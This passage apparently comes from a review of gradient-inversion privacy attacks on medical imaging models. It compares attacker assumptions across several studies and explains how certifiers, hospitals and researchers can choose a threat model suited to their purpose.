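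This method could mislead an attacker whose generator is unsuitable. A generator trained only on healthy lungs would produce healthy lungs all five times, whatever the patient's scan showed. Schwethelm and colleagues tested the method only on the three datasets where the generator suited the images, not on the mismatched X-rays.

If an audit of this kind recovers a face, the noise is too weak, but failing to recover one does not rule out that an attack with a better generator would succeed.

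| Work | What the attacker knows about the data | What the result promises |
|---|---|---|
| Balle and colleagues | All other records and the distribution of the missing one | No attack succeeds more often than κ · e^ε, if δ = 0 |
| Hayes and colleagues | All other records and a list that includes the missing one | A tighter limit on how often any attack on DP-SGD picks the right record |
| Ziller and colleagues | The number of values and, for PSNR, their range | An expected error of at least C²σ² for one specific attack |
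| Schwethelm and colleagues | Whatever a pretrained diffusion model has learned | An example of what one realistic attack recovers, with no upper limit |

### Matching the assumption to the purpose

*SoK: Let the Privacy Games Begin!* (2022) describes privacy attacks as formal games between an attacker and a model's developer, and recommends different games for different purposes. One game measures the worst-case risk to a record, and another gives the attacker the same knowledge but averages the risk over the other training examples. Choosing the game to suit the purpose also resolves much of the dispute about generators.

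Someone who certifies a defence for general use does not know which servers will run it or what data those servers will collect, and should therefore assume a well-informed attacker. Where possible, they should rely on a proof, because a different attack might succeed where the tested one failed. They also have to state κ, the number of images the attacker has to choose from, because the formula depends on both κ and ε, and reporting only "ε = 10" is incomplete. If no proof is available, they should at least test the defence against attackers who have a suitable generator and know how the defence works.

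A hospital assessing its risk in one project can be more specific and ask whether public scans of the same kind exist, whether the server's operator has a validation set, and whether its own software would reject a rewritten model. For chest X-rays, a realistic test would include a generator trained on a public collection. For a rare tumour, an attacker with a general image model may be more realistic, and a test without outside images would be a reasonable second case. The hospital should also consider how long the scans will stay sensitive, since the server's operator may acquire better data later. Du and colleagues and Guo and colleagues mainly address this kind of question, and their conclusions are more useful as estimates for particular systems than as general assurances.

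A researcher measuring how much a gradient reveals needs to test attackers with different levels of knowledge, and can compare each attack with its prior-only baseline. If an attacker can guess correctly 90% of the time without the gradient, the gradient can raise that accuracy by at most 10 percentage points, however much information it contains. An attacker who knows too little may fail to use information that the gradient contains, as happened with Hoefler and colleagues' search.
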